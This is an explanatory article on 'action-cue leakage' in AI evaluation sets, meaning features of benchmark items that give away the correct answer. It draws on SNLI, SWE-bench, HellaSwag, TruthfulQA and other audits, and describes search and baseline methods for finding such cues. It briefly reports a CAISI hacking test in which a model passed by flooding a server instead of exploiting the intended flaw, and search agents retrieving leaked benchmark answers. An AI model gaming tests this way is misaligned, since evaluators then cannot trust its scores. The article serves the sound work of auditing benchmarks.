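# Action-cue leakage in evaluation sets

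## What an action cue is and when a feature counts as one

Action-cue leakage is a flaw in benchmarks, the sets of questions with agreed right answers that researchers use to measure AI systems. It occurs when a question contains something that gives away the right answer, so that a model can score well without the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. The word "action" refers to the answers, which are decisions, such as which file a programmer should edit or which illness a doctor should treat. Leakage matters because people act on the scores. OpenAI relies on capability measurements in its decisions about deployment and safety, and warned in 2026 that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, the arguments that a model is safe enough to use.

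Here is an invented question for an office assistant that must act, ask or refuse:

> Priya's calendar for Thursday shows "Dana, budget" at 10:00 and "Dana, hiring" at 15:00. Priya writes: "Cancel my meeting with Dana on Thursday." Should the assistant (a) cancel the meeting, (b) ask Priya a question first, or (c) refuse?

And here is the same question with one more sentence in it:

> Priya's calendar for Thursday shows "Dana, budget" at 10:00 and "Dana, hiring" at 15:00. Priya writes: "Cancel my meeting with Dana on Thursday." She has not made clear which meeting she means. Should the assistant (a) cancel the meeting, (b) ask Priya a question first, or (c) refuse?

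Each version is an *item*, a test case with a situation, a request for a decision and often a list of options. The *gold action* is the action the benchmark scores as correct, here (b). The *intended evidence* is the information the authors expect a model to use to work out the gold action, here the two calendar entries. The added sentence is an *action cue*, a feature of an item that predicts the gold action without requiring the ability under test.

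With the calendar hidden, the first version reads as an ordinary order and cancelling looks right, but the second version still points to asking. A model that picks (b) on the second version may therefore have compared the calendar entries or picked up on one helpful sentence, and nobody can tell which from the score.

Benchmark builders run into sentences like this. *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) discarded generated scenarios that contained any of a list of phrases, including "failed to", "unable to" and "ignored the guideline". In *Self-Reflective APIs* (2026), the cue was in a note describing success, which explicitly told the agent to replace the coconut milk in a recipe.

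A word can be a cue even if it states nothing about the correct action. Suppose that most items with the gold action "ask" happen to contain the word "meeting", and most items with the gold action "cancel" don't. Each item looks fine by itself, and you can see the pattern only by counting across the whole set. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) shows how easily such patterns arise. Take a set with two possible answers, "act" and "ask", and a word that would be equally common with both if the writers had no habits. Suppose a writer discards a fraction *r* of the "act" items that contain the word, perhaps because they sound odd. The probability that a surviving item with the word has the gold action "ask" then rises from 1/2 to 1/(2 − *r*). If *r* is one half, that is two in three. Writing more items with the same habit leaves the proportion at two in three and makes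 it easier to detect. Gardner and colleagues claim only that the model gives a fair picture of the data that biased writers produce, not that writers work this way.

### The decision-time test

A feature that predicts the gold action is not automatically a cue. The two calendar entries predict it as well, and that is their job. Two questions separate the cases:

- Would a real decision-maker have this feature at the moment of deciding?
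- Does using it exercise the ability that the benchmark's authors claim to measure?

A predictive feature is an action cue if the answer to either question is no. *Decision-time information* is what a real decision-maker would know when deciding, before the outcome is known. Priya's assistant would have the calendar and the message, but no narrator pointing out that the message is ambiguous.

The question about timing comes from older work on predictive models. In 2012, Kaufman and colleagues described leakage as information about the target that would not legitimately be available at prediction time. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026), a paper on detecting money laundering, repeats their definition and their observation that leaky models tend to do very well offline and then fail silently in production. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) describe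 a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. A doctor wouldn't have that information about a new patient, and would have little use for the prediction if they did.

The mistake is common in medicine, where most data come from records that somebody completed after the fact. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) cites a review by Ramadan and colleagues of 92 studies that used MIMIC, a large database of hospital records, to predict outcomes within a hospital stay. In 37 of them, the researchers used diagnosis codes that hospitals finalised only after discharge.

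A feature can also be available at the right time even though using it doesn't demonstrate the ability being tested. Bug reports often name the file that needs fixing, and *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) found this in 63 of the 199 benchmark issues it checked. A programmer would see the file name too, but copying it doesn't show skill at locating faults.

Both questions depend on what the benchmark's authors claim, so the same feature can be legitimate evidence under one claim and misleading under another. Gardner and colleagues give the example of the word "amazing" in film reviews. If the aim is to sort reviews into favourable and unfavourable, relying on that word is sensible, because reviewers who use it mostly liked the film. If the claim is that a model understands how people express feelings in language, the word is misleading, because a competent reader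 knows that it also appears in sarcasm and after "not", and reads the rest of the sentence.

Whether a feature's timing makes it a cue also depends on what the model is for. Epic, an American health-software company, released a model for predicting sepsis that used antibiotic prescriptions as an input. The reporting guideline *REFORMS* (2023) explains that doctors typically prescribe antibiotics after diagnosing sepsis, so the model's performance looked better than it was. If Epic had offered the model for finding past sepsis cases in old records, the prescription would have been good evidence.

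Gardner and colleagues come close to treating every correlation as a fault, at least for tests of language understanding. They hold that no single word should carry any information about the answer, so in a two-way choice each answer should have a probability of exactly 0.5 whatever word appears. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replied that this groups together very different correlations. Suppose that reviewers happen to like pizza, so that both "pizza" and "amazing" go with praise in sentences such as "the pizza was amazing". Replacing "pizza" with "movie" doesn't change the verdict, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Only the correlation with "pizza" is spurious in the causal sense, because that word can change without changing the right answer.

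Eisenstein's swap also works on Priya's item. Deleting the sentence about her not having been clear leaves asking as the right action, while deleting one of the calendar entries makes cancelling right. Because removing the sentence doesn't change the gold action, an auditor can make a before-and-after comparison.

The swap doesn't settle every case. Inserting "not" into a review reverses the verdict, so by this standard negation is real evidence, even though it was one of the best-known giveaways in older language benchmarks. Eisenstein concludes that spurious correlation can't be meaningfully defined without knowledge of the subject, and Kapoor and Narayanan say much the same about which features are legitimate. An auditor therefore needs to write down the claim before looking for cues, and to get help from somebody who knows the job. Even then, some features stay in dispute, such as a car's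 own speed in driving benchmarks. Others are only partly legitimate. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, point out that a patient's written history can make a diagnosis easier for a fair reason, such as a cancer that everyone knew about at admission, and for an unfair one, such as wording chosen by an author who already knew the answer.

### Other faults that raise scores

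Auditors should distinguish action cues from other faults because the repairs differ. *Training contamination* means the model's training data included the test items, so the model may be recalling answers instead of working them out. *Search-time contamination* means a model with web access finds the answer during the test. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) found that search agents retrieved copies of the benchmark, including answers, for about 3% of questions. Accuracy on those questions fell by about 15% when they blocked Hugging Face, the site that hosted the copies.

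A *faulty grader* gives credit for the wrong thing. In a hacking test by CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a model had to crash a server through a particular security flaw and instead passed by flooding it with random data. The scoring rule itself can also be lopsided. According to *Asking Earns Nothing* (2026), the tool-use benchmark BFCL Multi-Turn has no place for a model that stops to ask, and one added line urging a model to act raised its official score by 13.5 to 23.5 points without improving its judgement of when to act. (Graders can err in the other direction too. In OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, the company reported that at least 59.4% of the coding problems it audited, drawn from those that models often failed, had flawed tests.)

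An action cue is part of the item and would still help a model that had not been trained on the item and had no web access, even under a perfect grader. This is a decent rule of thumb, though published figures don't always follow it. CAISI uses the term "solution contamination" both for answers on the web and for an answer that someone accidentally left in a configuration file inside the test environment. The second is much closer to an action cue. The scoring instructions in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) likewise put prompts that reveal the answer and unintended web searches on a single scale from 0 to 3. Two "leakage rates" may therefore not be comparable, because each team may have counted different things.

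### From SNLI to shortcut learning

The best-known case dates from 2018 and concerns SNLI, a dataset for language inference. To build it, researchers showed crowd workers a sentence, the premise, and asked them to write three more: one that had to be true given the premise, one that might be true, and one that could not be. A model was then given the premise and one of the new sentences, the hypothesis, and had to classify which of the three relations held.

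Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on only the hypotheses from SNLI. It got 67.0% right, although without the premises it should have done little better than guessing. This score is a *partial-input baseline*, the score of a model or simple rule that sees only part of each item. The natural comparison is a *constant baseline*, the score from giving the same answer every time, which was 34.3% on SNLI.

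The crowd workers had also taken understandable shortcuts. To contradict a sentence, they often added "not" or "nobody". To write something that might be true, they added a purpose, and to write something that had to be true, they used vaguer wording, such as "animal" instead of "dog". Some of this may come from the instructions, whose worked example included both an added purpose and vaguer wording.

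Gururangan and colleagues then split the test items by whether their premise-blind classifier had got them right. Three leading models of the time scored between 92.4% and 93.4% on the items it had solved, and between 69.4% and 72.7% on the rest. An audit makes a similar split into a *leaky subset*, the items in which it found a cue, and a *clean subset*, the items in which it found none. A gap in scores between the two subsets could also arise because the clean items are harder. The SNLI split therefore doesn't measure *inflation*, which is the part of a reported score, in percentage points, that disappears when an auditor removes the cue and changes nothing else.

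In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave a general account of this and many similar failures. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. For example, one pneumonia detector had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, partly by a metal token visible on the scan, and did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. They also distinguish the opportunity for a shortcut, which lies in the data, from the model's use of it. Auditors need that distinction because a benchmark can contain a cue that no model relies on. In *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) could predict the answers to several of nineteen benchmarks from single words and word pairs. They found only mixed evidence that language models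 were doing the same, and called those findings inconclusive.

The same fault appears in items that crowd workers didn't write. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a classifier trained on SNLI hypotheses alone scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on items written by GPT-4, so the machine-written items were if anything easier to guess. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to label answers as correct or incorrect in the two-choice version of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Half of the 1,580 answers are correct, so guessing would get 50%. The classifier got 68.9% from six surface features, such as length and negation, without seeing the question.

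"Action-cue leakage" is not an established term, so searching the literature requires other terms. Gururangan and colleagues used "annotation artifacts". *HypoNLI* (2020) adds "statistical irregularities", "partial-input heuristics" and "hypothesis-only bias". Other work calls the same fault, or a very similar one, "dataset bias", "answer leakage" or the "Clever Hans effect", named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic while watching its questioner.

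The auditor starts from a written statement of what the score is supposed to show and applies the decision-time test to any feature that might predict the gold action. The auditor searches the items for text that states the answer, then runs constant and partial-input baselines to find cues that a search would miss. The next step is *cue removal*, which means editing an item to remove the suspected cue without changing the gold action, then testing again. *Placebo edits*, which are similar in size but leave the cue in place, measure how much editing alone changes the score. A *positive control*, which is a cue planted on purpose, tests whether the audit can detect a cue at all. The auditor uses these results to estimate how much the cues inflate the score, then repairs the set and reports what was done.

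## Searching items for text that states the answer

The cheapest check in an audit is a text search. The auditor lists the words that would give each gold action away and looks for them in everything the model can read. The search needs no model and no statistics, and it finds the most embarrassing leaks, where the item simply contains the answer. It goes like this:

1. Save the text that the model actually receives, including instructions, tool outputs and error messages. Benchmarks usually store an item as several fields, and a program assembles them into a prompt.
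2. For each item, list the strings that would give the gold action away, such as names, values, file paths and fixes. Take them from the grader's own source code, because whatever the grader accepts is the answer.
3. Decide what counts as a match before looking at any results. A search for the answer "7" will hit every date, and a search for a whole sentence will hit almost nothing.
4. Search every field of every item and look at the matches by eye.
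5. Have people read a random sample of the items without a match, looking for paraphrases.

Priya's calendar item shows why the list of search terms takes some thought. The gold action is to ask her a question, but searching for "ask" is useless because the word is in every item's options. The list needs phrases that give a reason for asking, such as "not made clear", "ambiguous" or "which meeting". Those would catch the sentence added to the second version but miss "Priya is seeing Dana twice that day", which reveals the problem just as well, so people also have to read some of the items.

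A clean sample is weaker evidence than it looks. If readers go through 60 unmatched items and find no leak, up to about 5% of the unmatched items could still leak. (The rule of thumb is three divided by the number read, at 95% confidence.)

Auditors should save the assembled prompt because the software around a benchmark can add material that isn't in its data files. In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues examined nine test set-ups from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking of AI agents. In four of them, they confirmed that tasks, answers or hidden-test information had at some point got into prompts, examples or other parts of the software where they didn't belong. One reader is probably not enough to check for this kind of leak, since two of the researchers separately rated how exposed each set-up was and agreed on only six of the nine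 before discussing them.

### A leak that hid a difference

The note about coconut milk comes from *Self-Reflective APIs* (June 2026), in which Canedo and Chethan of Siemens tested how AI agents recover from errors. Their agent sent recipes to an API, an interface through which one program uses another. A validator rejected requests that broke its rules. One rule banned coconut milk from French dishes, and another required a particular brand of certified gluten-free flour. The agent could retry up to five times.

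The experiment compared three replies to a rejected request. The first was a generic error message. The second, the plain-English baseline, explained what was wrong with the recipe. The third, the treatment, gave the same explanation plus a machine-readable list of changes with the exact values to put in.

Canedo and Chethan expected the treatment to outperform the baseline, but in an early version the two roughly tied. When they looked into why, they found that the validator's plain-English messages contained the fixes, including brand names, replacement ingredients and exact amounts. They rewrote the messages to give only the diagnosis, for example that the recipe needed a specific certified brand of flour.

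The gap still didn't widen as much as the researchers expected, so they kept looking. They found that the program running the experiment was pasting each task's description and success criteria into the prompt. The criteria, which they had written to remind themselves what success looked like, gave the agent the answer under all three conditions.

With both leaks fixed, they ran ten tasks three times for each model and type of reply, which gave these success rates:

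| Model | Generic error | Plain-English baseline | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.0% | 60.0% | 96.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.7% | 46.7% | 86.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 20.0% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

The treatment now led the baseline by 36.7 and 40.0 points on the two Claude models. Its 13.3-point lead on GPT-4o mini could easily be chance with 30 attempts per cell (p = 0.435).

People usually look for a leak when a score seems too high, but here the symptom was a difference that seemed too small. A leak that reaches every condition helps the weaker one most, because the stronger one already has the information, so the gap shrinks. The same can happen when a benchmark compares two models. If both can find the answer in the item's text, the better model loses most of its advantage and the two get similar scores. An auditor who checks only suspiciously good results will miss this.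 Canedo and Chethan had a strong reason to investigate, since the tie would have overturned their main conclusion, but they might not have caught a leak that made their method look better.

Canedo and Chethan gave no success rates from before the audit, so "roughly tied" can't be converted into a figure for inflation. The meaning of the later gap is also debatable. They present it as the benefit of structured replies over prose, but after the audit only the structured reply contained the fix, so the two conditions differed in information as well as format. Before the audit both replies contained the fix and did about equally well, which might suggest that format matters little once the answer is there, but the leaking task prompts confounded that comparison too, so neither version isolates the effect of format. The fix in the baseline was a leak if the claim is that an API should tell agents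 how to repair a request, but a fair test of whether structure beats prose would put the fix in both replies.

Canedo and Chethan acknowledge that the lead also depends on the baseline messages, since richer diagnoses would have narrowed it and terser ones would have widened it. They repeated the experiment on a made-up billing service and got 100% for the treatment against 47.8% for the baseline. They tell readers to trust this result less than the recipe result, because they wrote the billing rules themselves and the suggested changes closely matched the answer key.

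The researchers blame the prompt leak on the common practice of having the same people write the tasks and the grader. Someone who knows what the grader accepts will naturally describe success in those terms, so any note, title or worked example can reveal the answer. The researchers missed the success criteria at first because those fields looked like internal notes. They advise checking both the task text and whatever the system sends back during the test. An item's author also shouldn't be the one to read the sample, because it's hard to judge what an item gives away when you already know the answer.

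Their search script follows the steps above fairly closely. It takes the fixes from the validator's tables of forbidden combinations and approved brands. Canedo and Chethan then added strings by hand that a capable model would recognise, such as the scaling ratio "1.625" and the worked example "11 eggs". The script scans every task field that the model sees and signals failure on any match, so a team can block the evaluation until somebody has fixed the item. (Some teams run a similar word list while they are still writing the items.)

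### Bug reports that contain the fix

Software engineering has the best-documented case. SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of 2,294 repair tasks taken from twelve open-source Python projects. Each starts from an issue, a bug report or request posted on the project's page. The model gets the original issue text and the code as it stood before the fix, and must write a change that passes tests it can't see (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). Two smaller selections became more popular than the full set. Lite has 300 tasks, and Verified has 500 that software engineers screened for OpenAI.

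People who write issues include what they have worked out so far, and some paste in the solution. SWE-Bench+ (2024) audited the problems that an agent called SWE-agent had solved using GPT-4, comparing the agent's patches by hand with the ones the projects had accepted. The issue or its comments contained the solution for 32.67% of the successful patches, and the tests were too weak to establish that the patch was right for 31.08%.

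When the researchers filtered out the problem cases, the agent's resolution rate fell from 12.47% to 3.97% on the full benchmark, from 18% to 9.33% on Lite, and from 22.4% to 10.0% on Verified.

These falls reflect weak tests as well as leakage. On the full benchmark, discounting only the leaked solutions would have lowered the rate from 12.47% to about 8.4%, slightly less than half of the total fall. Even that may overstate the effect of leakage, because comparing patches can't show whether the agent would have failed every leaked problem without the leak.

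The 32.67% figure is a share of the agent's successes, not of all SWE-bench items, and the agent presumably succeeded more often when it was given the solution. The figure also counts solutions in the comments. In the set-up OpenAI describes, the model receives only the original issue text, so a solution in a later comment is a leak only if the test software passes the comments to the model.

As far as scores are concerned, all of this is now only of historical interest. *What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) reports that the best result on Verified had reached 76.8% by September 2025. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026 because of flawed tests and because models had trained on the solutions. Removing stated fixes from the issues would not solve either problem.

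### When real reports name the file too

Far more issues name the file that needs changing than spell out the fix. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) measured how well models could name that file given only the issue text and the project's name. Ten models named the right file for 60% to 76% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. On the issues without file paths or import statements, accuracy was 50% to 70%, and each model scored 6 to 11 points lower than on the full set. This drop isn't a clean measure of inflation, since issues that don't mention a path may be harder in other ways. Liang and colleagues attribute much of the remaining accuracy to memorisation, which no search of the items can detect.

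In October 2026 Yang and colleagues added a control group, which earlier work lacked. They matched 199 issues from SWE-bench Verified one-to-one with issues from the same projects that had never been in SWE-bench. In each pair, the fixes dated from within a year of each other, the number of changed files differed by at most one, and the length of the issue texts differed by at most 200 words. They then searched both groups for the full path or bare name of any source file that the accepted fix had changed. They found one in 63 of the benchmark issues (31.7%) and 57 of the controls (28.6%).

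One objection is that SWE-bench is just realistic, because ordinary bug reports name the right file almost as often as benchmark items do, and that removing the file names would test models on reports that nobody writes. The control figure supports this objection. So do Liang and colleagues' counts, with the correct path in 27.0% of Verified issues and 25.7% of issues from seven popular projects outside SWE-bench. Yang and colleagues largely accept the objection and treat the search as a control on their measurements, not as evidence that the benchmark is compromised.

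The objection is right that file names are realistic, but they can still be cues. They should stay if the evaluation is meant to show that an agent can deal with issues as they arrive, but they are action cues, however common, if it is meant to show that the agent can find a fault from a description of the symptoms. *Potential Biases in Bug Localization* (Kochhar, Tian and Lo, 2014), a study of tools for finding faulty files, reported that bug reports which already name the faulty file substantially affect results, and recommended leaving them out of evaluations.

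A pasted fix is harder to justify in an issue than a file name, because it leaves little of the repair to do. Yang and colleagues also searched for pasted fixes. They counted a line of code from the accepted patch only if it had at least five tokens (such as names and symbols) and twenty characters, excluding spaces, because short lines like "return None" are common. They ignored code comments and recorded matches inside worked examples separately. In 18 of the 199 pairs, at least one of the two issues contained such a line, so the rate among benchmark issues was at most 9%, far below the 32.67% from 2024. The two figures are hard to compare because one comes from an exact search of a sample of items and the other from people reading an agent's successes.

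Removing leaky items can shrink an evaluation set and change its makeup. Yang and colleagues dropped a pair if either issue named a file, which removed 98 of their 199 pairs, although only about three in ten issues in each group named one. They dropped one more pair because both issues described the same bug. The benchmark issues they kept averaged 172 words, and the ones they excluded averaged 328. The documentation tool Sphinx supplied 21.8% of the retained pairs but only 8.2% of the excluded ones, while the machine-learning library scikit-learn supplied 5.9% of the retained pairs and 19.4% of the excluded ones.

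Longer reports naturally name more files, so the issues in the clean subset are shorter. They also come from other projects, and their fixes touched somewhat more files. A model may score lower on this subset because the file names are missing, or simply because it has less information to work with. The smaller sample also made it harder to tell whether models do better on benchmark issues than on the controls, which is what Yang and colleagues wanted to find out. GPT-4.1 had the right file among its three guesses for 71% of benchmark issues and 61% of controls, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −3 to +23 points.

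### What a search misses

Yang and colleagues call their counts lower bounds because an exact search finds only exact wording. In the recipe experiment, one cleaned-up error message stated that a meringue shouldn't contain a chemical leavener such as baking powder. The search missed it because it gave a diagnosis without naming a replacement, but anyone who knows what a meringue is can work out the fix from this. The plain-English baseline succeeded on that task in nine attempts out of nine, the same as the treatment. Hiding a number can fail in the same way. On the task with the 1.625 ratio, the message included the original amounts and the ratio but not the results, and models did the multiplication and succeeded in eight attempts out of nine.

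A programmer can tell roughly where to look from an issue that begins by importing "linear_model" from scikit-learn, even if the issue names no file. Liang and colleagues filtered out import statements for their stricter accuracy figure, but Yang and colleagues screened only for paths and file names. In medical texts, synonyms and symptoms can similarly hint at the diagnosis. Zhu and colleagues found that deleting the names of diagnoses did not change the accuracy gap they were measuring.

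A search can miss an answer even when the item states it word for word. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026), a study of long-term memory in AI agents, describes a leak detector that reused the benchmark's phrase matcher. The matcher deleted punctuation without putting a space in its place, so it would turn "status=shipped" into "statusshipped", and a search for "shipped" would find nothing. The agents were reading text full of punctuation, so the detector missed real leaks. Taking the answers from the grader is sensible, but its matching code needs to be tested separately. An auditor can plant a known answer next to an equals sign as a positive control and check whether the search finds it.

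String searches can't check some items. The same study had 69 multiple-choice questions whose answers were one to five characters long, and an answer like "B" or "yes" turns up by chance in almost any text. Another 156 questions relied on a language model to judge free-form answers, so there was no fixed string to search for. The researchers recorded those items as undecidable instead of counting them as clean. Other auditors should do the same, because reporting only the number of leaks found makes uncheckable items look safe.

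A trained classifier can help find paraphrases, but it doesn't replace the readers. *Evaluating Language Model Applications for Identifying Solution-Related Content in Issue Report Discussions* (2025) examines comments that a specially trained Llama 3 model got wrong and two other types of model got right. Eight were solutions it missed, often because the description was brief or abstract, and an exact search would probably miss those too. Another 43 were comments it wrongly labeled as solutions. One of these explained the cause of a bug, and its code and technical terms apparently caused the error.

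A string search also produces false positives, so someone has to check the matches. An error trace pasted into an issue can list a dozen files. If the right file is among them, the search reports a match, but the model still has to work out which file it is. The count is therefore a lower bound on how many items contain the answer in some form, but not on how many a model solved by reading it there, and it can't be used to calculate how many points the leak added to a score.

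The search is also limited to what someone thought to put on the list. It can't find patterns across items, such as the word "meeting" tending to appear when the correct action is to ask, or the correct option usually being the longest.

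## Testing how much can be solved from part of an item

Partial-input baselines, which hide part of each item, can find patterns across items that a text search misses. With Priya's calendar hidden, a model has no legitimate way to tell that her message is ambiguous. A correct answer on this one item proves little, since the model may have guessed "ask" by chance. But if a model chose the gold action on 80% of a thousand such items without any calendars, and no single action was correct more than half the time, something in the messages or the options would have to be revealing the answers.

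Most audits can get by with five baselines:

| Baseline | What it uses | What a high score shows | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant answer | Nothing from the item | One action is correct too often | Random guessing |
| Options only | The list of options | The correct option stands out, or the model knows enough to pick it | Random guessing or the best constant answer, whichever is higher |
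| Question only | The request, without the evidence or the options | The request gives the answer away, or the model already knows it | The best constant answer if all items share the same actions, and roughly zero if answers are free text |
| One metadata field | A label such as a category, source or tool name | The field maps onto the action | The best constant answer |
| Word-count classifier | How often each word occurs in the text | Wording differs between gold actions | The best constant answer, on items kept out of training |

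Giving the same answer to every item is the first test because it takes almost no work and sets the baseline for the others. If "ask" is correct in 60 of 100 calendar items, a score of 62% is almost no evidence that a model can do the task, even though random guessing among three options would get only 33%. The options-only test is useless on a set like Priya's, where every item has the same three options.

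*Video-Index* (2026), an audit of video-understanding benchmarks, calculates the score expected from random guessing using the number of options each item actually has, because some benchmarks declare a different number. If a benchmark declares four options but a third of its items have only two, random guessing scores 33%, not 25%, so an options-only score of 33% is no evidence of a cue. The audit also tests the strategy of always choosing the most common answer position, in case the correct option appears in one position too often.

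### Answering without the question

In *Does Question Really Matter?*, a 2026 AAAI conference paper, Cao, Pan and colleagues ran the options-only test on seventeen open models and six multiple-choice benchmarks. They removed each question and asked the models to pick the correct answer from the options alone. On MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, almost all the models scored more than half as high as they did with the questions included.

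The share of its score that a model keeps without the questions overstates how much it can solve without them, because guessing already gets 25%. LLaMA-2-7B scored 42.6% with the questions, so it would have kept 59% of its score by guessing. Qwen2-72B is a better example. It scored 82.7% with the questions and 48.8% without them, so it kept about 41% of its lead over guessing.

The effect was largest on HellaSwag, where a model must choose the most sensible continuation of a short text. According to the paper's introduction, some models exceeded 75% from the four options alone. The example in its results is slightly lower, with InternLM-2.5-7B scoring 74.9% without the text and 89.2% with it. On MMLU subjects such as algebra and logic, where the options are all numbers or all true/false statements, every model scored close to chance.

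Cao and colleagues then looked for the cause. Shuffling the options made almost no difference, so the position of the correct answer wasn't responsible. Replacing the wrong options with those from other questions in the same subject cut Qwen2-72B's MMLU score from 48.8% to 35.3%. They suspected that models had memorised particular sets of options, and tested this by training LLaMA-2-7B on the items from 15 MMLU subjects. Its options-only score rose from 30.8% to 63.1% on those subjects, and it rose from 27.7% to 36.5% on 15 others. They conclude that training contamination is the main cause.

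The experiment shows that contamination can produce high options-only scores, but not that it did so in the released models. The rise of nearly nine points on subjects outside the training data suggests that the model learned something more general than a list of answers. Replacing the wrong options would also lower the score of a model that compares the options with each other, even if it had not memorised them.

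Other studies point away from contamination. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, found that four models beat the best constant answer from options alone in 11 of 12 tests. To check for memorisation, they gave the models the question with four blank options, or with the correct answer repeated four times, and asked for the letter. Only a model that remembered the letter could do well, and the models almost never beat the constant baseline. (The test would miss a model that had memorised the items in a different order.)

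In *What the HellaSwag?*, Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025) found that removing the question from HellaSwag items left an average of 68% of models' predictions unchanged. Many of those predictions were wrong, which is hard to explain if the models were reciting memorised answers. A simpler explanation is that the wrong options differ from the correct ones, because HellaSwag's creators took the correct endings from existing texts and generated the wrong ones with the original GPT model. When Chizhov and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet annotate the items, it marked at least one wrong option as nonsense in 84.5% of them, and the correct option in 1.5%. Length was also a cue, as Llama 3.2 1B got 72% right when the correct option was the longest and 59% when a wrong one was.

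HellaSwag therefore has a flaw in how its items were written, in addition to any contamination. An auditor needs to know which problem is present, because writing new items removes contamination but repeats the flaw if they are written the same way.

### Models that work out the missing question

A model can get a high options-only score even when the items are well written. If it knows that spiders eat insects, it can rule out an option that says they eat grass without seeing the question. It may also be able to infer the question from the four options.

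Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested twelve models on three benchmarks, and all scored well above chance from the options alone. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. The researchers also read 180 reasoning traces from three of the models on ARC items. Some traces relied on shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, eliminated false options, noticed what the options had in common or guessed the question. Where a trace contained a guessed question, the guess matched the meaning of the original in 83% of successes and 9% of failures.

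This evidence is fairly weak. A written trace may not reflect how the model chose its answer, although these traces passed several consistency checks. The researchers also couldn't rule out that the models had partly memorized some questions in training. In the 2024 study, which used older models, the match was much weaker. LLaMA-2 picked the correct answer and guessed an answerable question in 43 cases, and in 42% of those its question had the same meaning as the original.

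Still, the reply is right about tests of knowledge. A model that eliminates false statements about science is using the knowledge that a science benchmark claims to measure. The reply is much weaker for a benchmark that claims to test whether a model can read a calendar, a patient's record or a picture, because a model could work out from the options what Priya's calendar probably contained without reading it.

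Reading the traces can help an auditor separate the two. One ARC item asked which object could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction and offered a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. When the researchers changed the correct option to a gas stove, the model no longer answered correctly.

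The format of the options also matters. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) reports that models could answer many legal exam items from the options alone when each option was a complete legal statement. On 1,655 items from LEXam, a set of Swiss university law exams, models scored at chance in the same test. LEXam's options only refer to numbered statements in the question, as in "ii and iii", so they contain nothing to judge. Such a set is a useful negative control, because an options-only test that found a cue there would be faulty.

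### Surface features of the answers

The argument about reconstructed questions does not apply to a rule that uses no knowledge of the subject. In September 2026, Namjoo and colleagues ran such a rule on TruthfulQA. Their classifier uses six features that can be measured without knowing whether an answer is true: the number of negations in the answer, whether it opens with one, the rate of hedging words, the number of words, their average length and how varied they are.

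They kept both answers to a question together when dividing the data, so that no pair had one answer in the training data and the other in the test data. Besides accuracy they reported AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then produced a cleaned version of the set:

| Version of TruthfulQA | Pairs | Accuracy | AUC |
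|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 790 | 68.9% | 0.715 |
| Cleaned | 476 | 52.2% | 0.528 |

The count of negations contributed most to accuracy, which fell to 62.5% on the original set without it. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that this cue is partly legitimate, because TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions and the truthful answer is often "no". But a model that has merely learned to prefer negative answers would also do well.

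To clean the set, they repeatedly removed the pair that most reinforced the pattern and refitted the classifier, until the AUC was no higher than 0.53. Then they put back any pairs that didn't push the AUC above that limit. Because the procedure was designed to reach a low score, that score isn't independent evidence that the cleaned set is free of cues. A classifier with six features will also miss many cues. Namjoo and colleagues cite work by Chandak and colleagues in which a small language model, trained to answer from the options alone, reached 83% on the two-choice TruthfulQA.

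The same six features did even better on HaluEval QA, a set of accurate and made-up answers, where their AUC was 0.973. The made-up answers averaged 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3. The auditors relied on AUC because accuracy can be misleading when most answers have the same label. On SelfCheckGPT and OpenBookQA, for example, the classifier's accuracy was high, but always choosing the most common label would have done about as well.

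### When one field determines the action

A single field can be enough to reveal the correct action. *GroundBench* (Sattigeri, 2026) follows up an evaluation in which vision-language models were shown a picture of an object and chose what a robot should do to it, such as push or pull. Naming the relevant part had raised the accuracy of eight models by 32 to 63 points. The name may have helped the models work out the mechanics, or they may have just associated the word "button" with "push".

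Sattigeri gave three OpenAI models either the part's category, such as "hinge_door" or "slider_button", or its region in the picture, marked with a point and a box. The test set had 19 objects.

| Information about the part | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category only | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Region only | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| None (always the most common action) | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

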